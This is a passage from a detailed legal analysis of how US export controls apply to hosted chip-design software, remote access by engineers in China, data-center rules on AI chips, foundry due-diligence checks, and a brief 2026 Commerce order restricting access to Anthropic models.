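The penalties should make vendors more careful. Cadence's criminal fine and forfeiture came to $117.8 million, and BIS imposed a separate civil penalty of $95 million. Because each agency gave credit for payments to the other, the total was a little over $140 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees to Plead Guilty*. That is about three times the value of what Cadence supplied, so on money alone, such sales would still look profitable to a company that thought it had less than a one-in-three chance of getting caught. This rough calculation leaves out the damage to a company's reputation and the risk that employees go to prison. It also treats the company as one decision-maker, although a salesperson may collect the commission while the company pays the fine.

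The plea agreement addresses some of these weaknesses. Cadence must maintain customer checks and periodic reviews, and have technical means to cut off access to sensitive technology. Its compliance executives must have enough independence from management to do their job. The Justice Department decided an outside monitor was unnecessary, partly because Cadence had already hired more compliance staff and improved its screening.

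A KYC rule for hosted tools could also give BIS or an independent auditor access to the login and usage records. Checking those records would be much easier than inspecting copies of the software on customers' machines in China. It would also let someone besides the vendor decide whether to investigate an account that the vendor profits from.

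## When remote use does transfer something controlled

A hosted design session almost always involves some export. Under the EAR, showing someone technology can be an export, as sending it can. Even if the program and its key stay in Oregon, the engineer in Shanghai spends months reading layouts, design rules and manuals on the screen. But many of these exports need no license. In the worked example, where an unlisted company designs a phone processor, the vendor can probably run the service from Oregon without one. The vendor's position would be much weaker if the PDK included libraries for more sensitive chips, or if the customer were on the Entity List.

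### What the engineer can read

Under section 734.15 of the EAR, a release occurs when a foreign person's inspection of an item, visual or otherwise, reveals technology or source code subject to the EAR. Spoken and written exchanges of technology or source code are also releases.

Remote access can require export authorization even when the controlled item stays on its server. BIS gives an example in its answers to frequently asked questions, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). If a British employee in the United Kingdom logs in to an American server and reads controlled technology, the company needs the same authorization it would need to export that technology to the United Kingdom. By the same reasoning, a vendor that shows the team in Shanghai a foundry's process data needs whatever authorization it would need to email the data to China.

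Running the design tool is different, because the definition of inspection doesn't mention object code. BIS also said in 2016 that giving foreign persons in the United States access to controlled equipment or software doesn't by itself trigger a license requirement. The requirement depends on whether they learn controlled technology from it.

Inspecting an item releases technology only if the inspection reveals it. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in the preamble to its 2016 rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, that a brief look at an item doesn't necessarily release the technology for making it, and that theoretical access isn't a release. This covers the encrypted parts of a PDK, but it doesn't help much with design rules, which engineers consult every day and could copy out by hand.

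In one intermediate case, an engineer could run thousands of simulations and work out from the results roughly how an encrypted transistor model behaves. By BIS's reasoning, the mere possibility of this isn't a release, but a successful attempt might be. Parts of a PDK are code, such as the rule files that a checking tool reads and the scripts that draw transistors. If the engineer can open these as text, the vendor may be releasing source code as well as technology.

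Even when remote access clearly releases technology, it needs a license only if the technology's classification and destination require one. The main controls on manufacturing technology would cover a design kit that included libraries for 3A001 chips, such as radiation-hardened ones. A kit for phone processors normally lacks those libraries, so the team can probably read it without a license. The vendor still has to check, because a foundry may include more in its kit than one customer needs.

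Manuals are usually less of a problem. According to BIS, information counts as technology for the "use" of an item only if it covers all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, unless the control list entry names some of these separately. An ordinary operating manual does not cover all six. A document explaining how the tool's algorithms work would be more sensitive, since it could help a Chinese vendor develop a competing product. Manuals the vendor publishes openly are outside the EAR.

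The server's location can affect whether the PDK is subject to the EAR. BIS says that foreign technology is subject to the EAR while it is on a server in the United States, although storing it there doesn't make it American in origin. A Taiwanese foundry's PDK is therefore subject to the EAR while it is on a server in Oregon. If the foundry sent the PDK directly to a server in Malaysia instead, the EAR might not apply to it, unless it contained enough American technology or fell under one of the rules on foreign products made with American technology. However, moving the server to Malaysia would also mean exporting the program there.

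### Passwords

The EAR have a separate rule for "access information", which includes passwords, decryption keys and network access codes that let someone reach encrypted technology or software in unencrypted form. If a company would need a license to transfer the technology or software, section 734.19 requires a comparable license to transfer the access information, but only if the company knows that the transfer will lead to an unauthorized release.

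The person who uses the password has a stricter duty. Under section 734.15(b), anyone who causes a release, to themselves or to someone else, needs the authorization that an export would need, even if they didn't know the technology was controlled. BIS explained that when someone hacks into a database, the hacker causes the release, not the company that put the technology there. But the company is still liable if it conspired with the hacker or knew what would happen.

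Suppose a design firm in Singapore opens an account with a software vendor and gives the password to an engineer at Huawei, who reads PDK data that Huawei would need a license to receive. The engineer has caused the release, and the firm is probably liable too because it knowingly passed on the password. The vendor isn't liable if it had no reason to suspect that the firm had shared the password this way.

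In the worked example, the vendor can't claim it didn't know about the transfer, because it issued accounts to a team it knew was in Shanghai and put the PDK on the server for them to use. If the PDK required a license, the vendor would need to get it before anyone logged in.

A note to section 734.19 gives some support to critics who compare a login with such a password. Under the note, a "release" of software in that section includes object code as well as source code. The law firm Benesch reads a cross-reference to section 734.19 as adding another way software can be released.

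The usual reply that a login doesn't let the engineer obtain the program still holds for a properly run service. But if the login did let the engineer copy the program files, then under the note, giving someone in Shanghai the password would need the same license as sending them the object code. A vendor whose service includes a general-purpose desktop therefore has a legal as well as a commercial reason to block users from copying the tool out of it.

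### Encrypted data

Section 734.18 exempts sending, taking or storing technology or software that is end-to-end encrypted, provided no third party has the means to decrypt it. Data passing through a Group D:5 country on the internet doesn't count as stored there.

BIS treats remote access as "sending" for this purpose, so a session could meet the conditions while the data is on its way to the engineer. The protection ends when a foreign person reads the data. The British employee's access is therefore a release even if the company encrypts the connection. An American colleague in the United Kingdom can use the same encrypted connection without an export. Encryption stops others from reading the PDK data on its way to the team in Shanghai, but it doesn't remove any license requirement for showing the team that data.

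The provision is more useful for backups. An American chip company could keep encrypted copies of its design files in Malaysia, though not in Shanghai, without this counting as an export.

A vendor might also try to use the provision to put its design tool on Malaysian servers, since the sender and the recipient can be the same person. But the servers have to decrypt the program to run it, and the provision does not address running software. The safer view is that the vendor exports the program to Malaysia.

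### Keys the host keeps and keys the customer gets

A vendor needs a license to send a key for a 3D006 tool to Shanghai, but not to keep the key with the program on a server in Oregon. If the server is in Malaysia, the vendor exports both the program and the key.

The difference is less clear when a tool needs permission from a license server to start each job. Suppose the tool is on the customer's machine in Shanghai and the server is in Oregon. The customer never gets a permanent key, but the server sends a message across the border that lets the tool run. Sending that message probably counts as exporting a key, because otherwise vendors could avoid the rule by sending short-lived permissions instead of annual keys.

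The rule's wording creates a harder problem for hosted tools. It covers keys that "allow users the ability to use" software, and Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys* summarizes it in similar words. A login to a hosted design tool also allows someone to use software. On a literal reading, a vendor that issued an engineer in Shanghai an account for a 3D006 tool would be exporting a key and would need a license.

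The vendor has the better argument. The rule equates "software keys" with "software license keys", which ordinarily means codes that activate a copy of a program. Section 734.19 also covers passwords in a separate paragraph, where liability depends on what the company knew. That condition would have little effect if passwords also counted as software keys. BIS presented the rule in December 2024 as a clarification and did not say it was reversing its advice on hosted software. However, BIS did say when explaining the rule that keys for chip design tools could have a significant impact on military programs. A vendor would be wise to ask BIS before relying on its own interpretation.

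BIS excluded keys that unlock dormant functions in an item from its key rule, but warned that new or changed features may alter the item's classification. A vendor could deliver a general-purpose tool with its gate-all-around functions locked and enable them later. The key rule wouldn't cover the unlocking, but the program might fall under 3D006 once the functions were available, or even before. On a hosted service, the vendor can enable these functions for selected accounts without sending anything.

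### The Shanghai session, item by item

The verdicts below assume the facts of the worked example.

| Item | Is there an export? | Is a license likely to be necessary? | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the program in Oregon | No | No | Settled in BIS guidance, but not by a court |
| Copy of the program sent to Malaysia | Yes, to Malaysia | Yes, unless an exception applies | Settled |
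| Software key kept in Oregon | No | No | Settled |
| Logins for the team | Probably not | Probably not | Contested, because of the wording on keys and access information |
| Readable PDK data on the screen | Yes, if it reveals technology subject to the EAR | Probably not for a phone processor | The principle is settled; how much the screen must reveal is not |
| Encrypted PDK models | No, while the engineer can't read them | No | Mostly settled |
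| Unpublished manuals and technical support | Yes, if they contain technology subject to the EAR | Usually not | The principle is settled; the answer depends on the content |
| Design files uploaded to Oregon | No | No | Settled |
| Reports and the finished layout | Yes, when they leave Oregon | Probably not for a phone processor | Contested as to who is the exporter |

The uploads need no authorization under the EAR because they are going into the United States. The layout is information for producing a chip, so it is technology, and it is subject to the EAR while it is in Oregon. BIS's 2009 opinion suggests that the vendor isn't the exporter when customers retrieve their own data. For a phone processor, it matters little who the exporter is, since the layout probably needs no license for China. If the team were designing an AI chip covered by entry 3A090, the layout could well need a license,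 and it would matter a great deal whether the vendor or the customer was responsible.

The view that hosted use isn't an export is mostly right about the program, but the user still receives some technology subject to the EAR. This gives critics of that view little support, because the technology in a typical session is less tightly controlled than the tool. A company in Shanghai needs a license to buy the 3D006 tool, but it probably doesn't need one to see everything required to use it.

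### Chinese engineers in American design centers

Suppose a Chinese citizen works at a chip company's design center in Oregon. Under the deemed export rule, releasing technology or source code to her is an export to China. The rule is based on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian. US citizens and lawful permanent residents aren't foreign persons, and neither are some protected groups such as refugees.

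She can still run a 3D006 tool at her desk, since the rule leaves out object code. This is probably because the rule is aimed at knowledge a person can take home. Source code shows how a program works, and technology shows how to make something. Someone who runs a finished program learns how to use it but not how to build another. Reconstructing source code from object code is possible but difficult, and BIS doesn't treat the possibility as a release.

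A chip design company that employs a Chinese citizen has to check what she can read. If a project's process design kit (PDK) contains technology that needs a license for China, the company needs the license before it gives her access. An electronic design automation (EDA) vendor that hires a Chinese citizen to write the gate-all-around functions of its 3D006 tool will generally need a license, because the new employee will read controlled source code.

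Little changes if the engineer visits her family in Shanghai and logs in from there. The tool stays in Oregon, so under BIS's opinions the company still hasn't exported it. Any technology she reads there leaves the United States for China, but China was already the relevant country when she read it in Oregon. But if she takes a laptop with a copy of the tool on it, the company is exporting the tool and needs a license.

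When a British engineer reads controlled technology in Oregon, his company makes a deemed export to the United Kingdom. If he reads it on a hotel computer in Shanghai, the company is exporting it to China. An American engineer could probably read the same technology there over an encrypted connection without causing an export, as long as nothing was intentionally stored in China and no foreign person saw it.

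A company with a design center in Singapore has to consider deemed reexports, which are releases to nationals of a third country. BIS exempts some releases to regular employees if the company has procedures to prevent diversion and meets further conditions. One option is to screen employees for substantive contacts with Group D:5 countries, such as regular travel to China or a home there. BIS presumes that an employee with such contacts raises a risk of diversion, unless it decides otherwise. The release must also take place in the United States or in a country where the company operates. A release to an engineer from the Singapore center who logs in from China could therefore fall outside the exemption if the company has no operations there.

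### Listed companies and military users

The Entity List's license requirements apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. The rules on military end users in China apply to the same transactions but cover a shorter list of items. Neither treats remote use of a program as an export, so in principle Huawei could use a hosted circuit simulator without a license.

In practice, a vendor would find it hard to provide such a service lawfully. Huawei's license requirement extends to EAR99 items, so the vendor would need a license to give it even an unpublished EAR99 manual, which an unlisted company could receive without one. The same would apply to the vendor's connection software, technical answers from its support staff, and PDK data on an Oregon server. The vendor would have to limit Huawei to published manuals and a publicly available remote desktop program, and offer almost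 no support. Even then, Huawei's own layout would be subject to the EAR when it left Oregon, and the vendor would have to rely on the 2009 opinion to say that the vendor wasn't the exporter.

The gap in the Entity List is therefore narrower than a simple reading of the advisory opinions suggests. A vendor that hosted design tools for a listed company without a license would run a serious risk, though not because of the program itself.

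Some rules apply to services even when no item moves, and BIS named two of them in 2016. Section 744.6, which BIS had already cited in its 2009 opinion, limits US persons' help for weapons programs. General Prohibition 10 bars actions that include servicing an item when a person knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. BIS also said in its answers that the EAR can apply to services involving people whom it has denied export privileges.

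Under General Prohibition 10, an EDA vendor's support engineer couldn't knowingly help a customer repair a smuggled copy of a 3D006 tool, even by giving advice that contained no controlled technology. And if the vendor had put the tool on Malaysian servers without a required license, it could commit a second violation by continuing to maintain it there.

BIS has widened the restrictions on US persons since 2016. In October 2022 it added activities that support the development or production of certain chips in China, according to its December 2024 rule. This restriction concerns work at advanced chip factories in China, and the phone processor in the example will come from a foundry elsewhere. Hosting the design tool therefore seems to fall outside the restriction, even though designing a chip is part of developing it. A vendor would have much more reason to worry if the project used a PDK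 from an advanced Chinese foundry.

The restrictions on supporting military-intelligence organizations would matter only if the vendor knew that the team in Shanghai worked for one.

### The order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department seemed to abandon BIS's usual view of remote use, though only for one company and for less than three weeks. Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in a letter dated 12 June. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes the license requirement as applying "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement expressly included deemed exports.

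The sentence Bloomberg quoted doesn't mention remote use, but Anthropic read the order as requiring it to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including those it employs. It couldn't block only those users at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so it turned off both models for everyone.

A second letter suggests that Anthropic had understood correctly. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that safeguards were in place "to permit certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He lifted the license requirement for a list of organizations and their foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown, the approved organizations were American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. American organizations don't need an export license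 to use a model in the United States, so the exemption mattered mainly for their foreign employees. Lutnick seems to have assumed that letting those employees use the hosted model would be a deemed export.

On 30 June he withdrew the license requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter stating that a license was "no longer required" to export or transfer them, including through deemed exports. The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

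The order's legal basis was doubtful. BIS can tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that BIS has often used such letters for chip exports to specific parties in China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns military-intelligence users and uses in certain countries and so hardly explains a license requirement for a Canadian civilian. He also cited a provision of ECRA on interim controls for emerging technologies.

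Four House members asked in a letter whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in ECRA (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

The order also depended on an unusual idea of what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers whether the government could control the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy of it), its answers, or any access to the running model. The weights fit the EAR best, but ordinary users don't receive them. An answer could count as "technology" under the EAR if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. The theory that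 all access is an export is the hardest to reconcile with the usual treatment of SaaS.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access alone isn't a release, because a user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. Commerce might have replied that users can ask a model enough questions to train a copy of it. The essay compares this to object code, which BIS excludes from deemed exports even though someone can laboriously turn it back into source code. The comparison fits a design tool even more closely, because the tool is object code.

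A court is less likely to settle the matter now that the license requirement has been withdrawn. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, a week before the withdrawal, and asked the court to vacate the order.

If the Commerce Department applied its apparent theory consistently, an EDA vendor would need a license for the team in Shanghai. In both cases, the program stays on a server and a foreign user gets the results. The government would have an easier starting point with a 3D006 tool, because BIS already lists it as controlled and requires a license to send it to China.

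But the theory may not apply to design tools. Mayer Brown says that the department may have treated the models themselves as controlled technology, which would be a first. If so, the department could argue that using a model reveals technology. It couldn't easily argue that about a design tool, because the EAR classify design tools as software and users don't see the source code. The theory that a model's answers are technology applies to design tools only in part. A chip layout is technology, but whether it needs a license depends on its own classification, and the layout of a phone processor probably doesn't need one.

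Mayer Brown also offers a narrower explanation, that the department was concerned about the models' offensive cyber capabilities and didn't mean to regulate hosted software generally. The speed of the withdrawal fits this explanation, as does BIS leaving its three advisory opinions on its website. The department never published its reasoning, though, so an EDA vendor can't rule out a similar letter.

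Such a letter would be easier for the vendor to follow if it covered only customers in China, because the vendor knows which companies hold its accounts. A ban on all foreign nationals would cause much the same trouble Anthropic had. The vendor doesn't necessarily know the citizenship of every engineer at an American chip company, and would have to get this from its customers before it could keep the service running for anyone.

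## Whether the rules on rented computing reach chip design

The November 2026 rule's limits on remote access to rented computing cover advanced AI chips. Most hosted design tools run on ordinary processors, so the limits affect very little chip design. The rule could still stop the Shanghai team's phone processor, because another part makes it much harder for Chinese companies to have advanced chips manufactured abroad, wherever the design tools ran.

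### What the rule requires

Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Chinese group can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS will decide applications case by case.

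The threshold is 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so a provider can't stay under the threshold by spreading the work over several connected sites.

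The rule covers the chips in entry 3A090, except separate high-bandwidth memory, and the computers in entry 4A090 that contain such chips. The chips and computers stay covered when a foreign company builds them into its own equipment. The rule also covers associated software and technology. This might include the few design tools that fall under 3D001, if a vendor sent one to a data center above the threshold.

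A data center might buy chips to serve European customers and start renting them to Chinese ones a year later. At that point, BIS requires the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer to get a license, because a change of use can count as a transfer even if the chips haven't moved.

Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that don't "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to cut off their supply of chips than a finding that they have broken the law. BIS may have chosen this wording because a data center that carries on as before isn't obviously exporting or transferring anything.

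The license requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says it exempted them because they don't pose the same threat to national security. Simulating heat in a phone processor seems to pose no greater threat than these systems do, but BIS made no similar exemption for engineering work. EDA vendors can request one in public comments until 19 January 2027.

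### Why a login is still not an export

BIS requires a license to ship or transfer the chips. It did not declare that a Chinese customer receives an export by logging in to a data center, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule that way. The requirement to get a license after a change of use comes closest to regulating remote access, but that license is for the new use of the chips, and the data center or another party to the transfer has to get it.

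The license requirement doesn't cover chips delivered to data centers in the United States, although one of BIS's descriptions of the rule seems to include them. BIS refers to "overseas data centers" in its summary but to data centers "wherever located" a few pages later. The requirement applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. If a U.S. data center buys its chips from an American distributor, nobody exports them. Shipping chips to it from a factory in Taiwan isn't a reexport either, because the chips are entering the United States, and an in-country transfer has to take place within a foreign country.

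A data center in Oregon can therefore apparently rent thousands of AI chips to a company in Shanghai without a license under this rule, while one in Malaysia can't. One possible reason is that the government has more power over a data center at home, where it can demand records or order the operator to stop. BIS's stated aim was also narrower than stopping all remote use. Its press release referred to data centers in third countries that let people get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

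If BIS wrote a similar rule for design tools installed abroad, it could also treat a vendor's later decision to serve Chinese companies as a change of use. But the vendor could serve those companies from the United States instead, unless Congress passed a law like RASA.

The rule also requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American EDA vendor could therefore put AI chips in its own Malaysian data center fairly easily, but a Malaysian company that wanted to rent servers to the vendor might need a license to get them.

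### How BIS came to control remote use through shipments

For several years, BIS had been looking for a way to address rented chips. In October 2023 it asked for public comments on how to respond if Chinese companies used IaaS to get around the chip controls. The next month it began requiring a license to send advanced chips to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, even those located outside China.

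BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, went further by creating a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and a control on the weights of some AI models. Foreign data centers could get advance approval to receive chips only if they accepted certain conditions. One set of conditions required them to get BIS's permission before training the most powerful models as IaaS for companies based outside a list of countries. They could still rent out chips for inference, which means running an already trained model. BIS said it would prohibit that only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States.

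BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it. In the meantime, BIS continued to control remote use through conditions on shipments. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for licenses to export certain chips to China, including that the recipient screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

What the law required before November is now in dispute. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says data centers were free to provide remote access to users in places where exporting the chips themselves would have required a license. In the new rule, BIS made several assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that served Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster calls them "significant but contestable".

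The disagreement may depend on whom the chips were for. BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for chips that are "for" companies with Chinese headquarters. If a Malaysian data center operator bought a thousand H100s to fill an order from one Chinese customer, BIS could argue that the chips were for that customer from the start. The operator could answer that it owned and ran the chips and only sold a service, which BIS had said in 2009 was not subject to the EAR.

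Both arguments have some force. The advisory opinions concerned the service, so they don't settle whether someone needed a license to ship the chips. But BIS also said that the same guidance didn't require genuine data center operators who otherwise followed the EAR to stop using their chips. And if serving Chinese customers had clearly been illegal, BIS would have had less reason to create a new license requirement and allow 90 days to comply with it.

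This dispute has little direct effect on 3D006 tools, because whether a vendor needs a license depends on the country it sends the tool to, not on where the company using it is headquartered. It could matter more for companies on the Entity List. If a vendor installed a copy of a design tool in Malaysia specifically for Huawei, BIS could argue that Huawei was the end user of that copy and that the vendor needed a license to send it. The argument would be weaker if the vendor had installed the copy for customers in general.

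### Working out the threshold for design jobs

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. It takes roughly 760 H100s to reach the threshold. On Nvidia's published figures, the newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and the B300 up to about 60,000, so roughly 330 B200s or 200 B300s would be enough.

The rule doesn't cover ordinary processors, so a data center that has only those doesn't need this license, no matter how many chips it helps Chinese companies design. The rule probably doesn't cover emulators without AI chips either.

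| Design job | AI chips in use | TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a 7-nanometer layout on 4,000 processor cores | None | 0 | 0% |
| Simulating circuits on GPUs | 64 H100s | 1.0 million | 8% |
| Running AI assistants for 200 engineers | 100 H100s | 1.6 million | 13% |
| Computational lithography for a chip factory | 4,000 H100s | 63 million | 527% |

The layout check is based on Siemens' test of Calibre with AMD and Microsoft. The chip counts for circuit simulation and AI assistants are only illustrations, but they show how far below the threshold a design team would normally be. To reach it, each of the 200 engineers would need almost four H100s.

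The lithography figure comes from Nvidia's 2023 claim that 500 of its H100 systems, with eight chips each, could do the work of 40,000 ordinary systems. Those 500 systems would be more than five times the threshold. But chip factories and mask makers do most of this work, not design companies. The rule could therefore affect a Chinese factory that wanted to rent GPUs abroad to prepare its masks. This is probably the clearest case in which the rule would restrict the use of EDA software.

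Because TPP measures speed, the threshold doesn't seem to depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s for a weekend before tape-out would exceed the threshold, while one that rented 700 for a year would not, despite getting more than a hundred times as much computing. This is awkward for chip design, where demand for computing tends to rise sharply near the end of a project.

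The rule could also cover a small design job because of a data center's other customers. BIS's introduction refers to access by "an entity", which suggests that each company has its own threshold. Morrison Foerster instead describes a threshold for computing supplied to Chinese companies, in the plural, and suggests that operators consider separating those customers from the rest. If BIS adds the customers together, a data center that already rents 740 H100s to Chinese AI companies couldn't rent 64 more to a chip designer without passing the threshold. Its operator might turn the designer away rather than apply for a license.

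The form of the cloud service probably makes no difference. BIS refers to "direct or indirect access" and to computing power provided "to or for" a company, which seems broad enough to cover vendor-run SaaS. The rule is wider in this respect than the Senate version of RASA, which would cover only IaaS. An EDA vendor that ran a large language model in Malaysia to help Chinese engineers would have to count the AI chips it used for them, even if the engineers saw only a chat window.

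There are no public figures for how much hosted design work runs on AI chips. But the rule applies only if the data center is outside the United States, the customer or its parent is headquartered in China or a similarly restricted country, and the computing exceeds a threshold that few design teams could reach alone. Even among Chinese customers, it probably affects a few percent of hosted design work at most, and much of that would be lithography or work that shares a data center with AI companies. This part of the rule doesn't cover the Shanghai team in either Oregon or Malaysia, because the team's servers have no AI chips.

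### The check at the foundry

When the Shanghai team finishes its layout, it still needs a foundry to make the chip. If the foundry needs a license to deliver the chip, the United States can stop the project by denying it, even though the vendor needed no license to let the team use the design tool.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the foundry due diligence rule, created this check in January 2025. BIS worried that customers were misdescribing AI chips to get foundries to make them. Its earlier guidance had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but it had found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits. A customer could also order a modest chip and have another company package it into a much more powerful product.

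BIS noted that contracts could prohibit foundries from analyzing a customer's design file, and that a chip's performance was hard to judge from the file even when they could analyze it. It therefore based the rule on facts that are easier to check. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can establish the number of transistors with the company that packages the chip.

The foundry has to presume that a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometer process, or a more advanced one, is an AI chip covered by 3A090.a. It then needs a license unless it can overcome the presumption, for which it originally had these options:

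- The chip's designer is on a list of companies that BIS has approved, or has a temporary status called "authorized".
- The foundry itself verifies that the finished chip is below a transistor limit, normally 30 billion.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved verifies this instead.

The November 2026 rule removes the two transistor checks for many designers. According to the Korean news report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a designer can no longer use them if it or its ultimate parent is in a country of concern, such as China or Russia, or in one of the five countries for which BIS added a license requirement. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up fronts in Southeast Asia and dividing an AI chip into parts small enough to pass the check.

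These designers can now avoid a license only through approved or authorized status. AsiaOne's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that a US government list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek but no mainland Chinese company. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave other designers more time by moving the application date from April to 31 December 2026. After that date, applicants may count as authorized for 180 days.

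The Shanghai team's gate-all-around processor is far more advanced than the 16-nanometer threshold, so the presumption applies. Phone processors often have fewer than 30 billion transistors. Apple's A17 Pro, from 2023, has 19 billion. Before November, the foundry could probably have confirmed the transistor count and delivered the chip without a license. Now it needs one, even though a phone processor isn't an AI chip for data centers. It would also need a license to deliver the chips to Singapore, because the requirement covers Chinese companies outside China.

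TSMC immediately told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer obtained a US license, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, whose report AsiaOne carried. Affected Chinese designers can generally still use TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometer processes if the chip doesn't use high-bandwidth memory or need advanced packaging. TSMC also requires closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes. The Financial Times reported that Samsung had also suspended some shipments.

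### Designs that avoid the foundry check

A design manufactured at a Chinese factory avoids the check in practice, because the factory is unlikely to ask Washington for permission to deliver a chip to a Chinese customer. BIS might still claim authority over the chip, since making advanced chips generally requires American tools or technology. The United States tries to limit these factories mainly by restricting their equipment, but Huawei's 7-nanometer chip in 2023 showed that they could still make fairly advanced products.

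The foundry check is more useful for 3D006 tools, which are used to design gate-all-around chips, than for multipatterning tools under 3D993.b. Every foundry that Caixin Global or Richardson and Aarne named as having or adopting gate-all-around technology is headquartered outside China. A Chinese company that uses a hosted 3D006 tool will therefore probably have to go to one of them, and the foundry will need a license to deliver the chip. But Chinese factories can make advanced chips by multipatterning, so a Chinese company can use a hosted tool to design for one of them without involving a foreign foundry.

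A design can also pass through a company that appears to have no connection with China. If a German firm orders the chip and hides its Chinese owner, the foundry may still be able to use the transistor checks. The foundry has the same difficulty identifying its customers as an EDA vendor does, but it handles a physical product, knows where the chips go for packaging, and has good reason to investigate a large order.

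The presumption doesn't apply to chips made on older processes or to designs that nobody manufactures. The second exception matters because a team that spends two years on an advanced design gains experience even if it never gets the chip. The team could also keep the design until a Chinese factory can make something similar, though it would have to redo much of the layout with that factory's PDK.

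For gate-all-around chips, the foundry check does more to limit what a Chinese company gains from hosted tools than the rule's limits on rented computing do. It also works even if the company has smuggled the tool or cracked its license key, whereas a law on remote access would not. But it is a blunt way to control AI chips. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, warned that it also threatened chips for smartphones, televisions and cars.

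### First reactions to the rule

Many companies have treated the rule as a restriction on AI and chip manufacturing. By early December, the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or canceled, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The firm expected that Chinese AI companies might train models in China and run them in foreign data centers. The rule could still apply to them, because BIS refers to both training and running models.

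In its press release, BIS said that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An EDA vendor therefore has reason to doubt that the rule reflects BIS's considered view of remote access in general. BIS wrote the advisory opinions on hosted software, but other parts of the government may want to handle them differently.

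## How the EU, the UK and Japan treat access to hosted software

German export officials take almost the opposite view from BIS. They think a company can export a listed program by letting someone outside the EU use it, even if that person can't download it. This matters for the US debate because opponents of a remote access rule expect Chinese customers to move to servers or vendors in other countries. Moving would be hard for gate-all-around tools, mainly because US law applies to American software abroad rather than because of what other governments do.

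To compare the three systems, suppose a company in Munich, London or Osaka hosts a gate-all-around design tool on a server in the same city. Its staff there issue accounts to the team in Shanghai, which can run the tool but can't download it.

### The EU's definition

Under the European Union's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821*, exporters include those who "make available in an electronic form" listed software or technology to people outside the Union, and the definition of an export has matching wording. The general US definition of an export has no such phrase, so BIS could ask only whether the vendor had sent the program somewhere.

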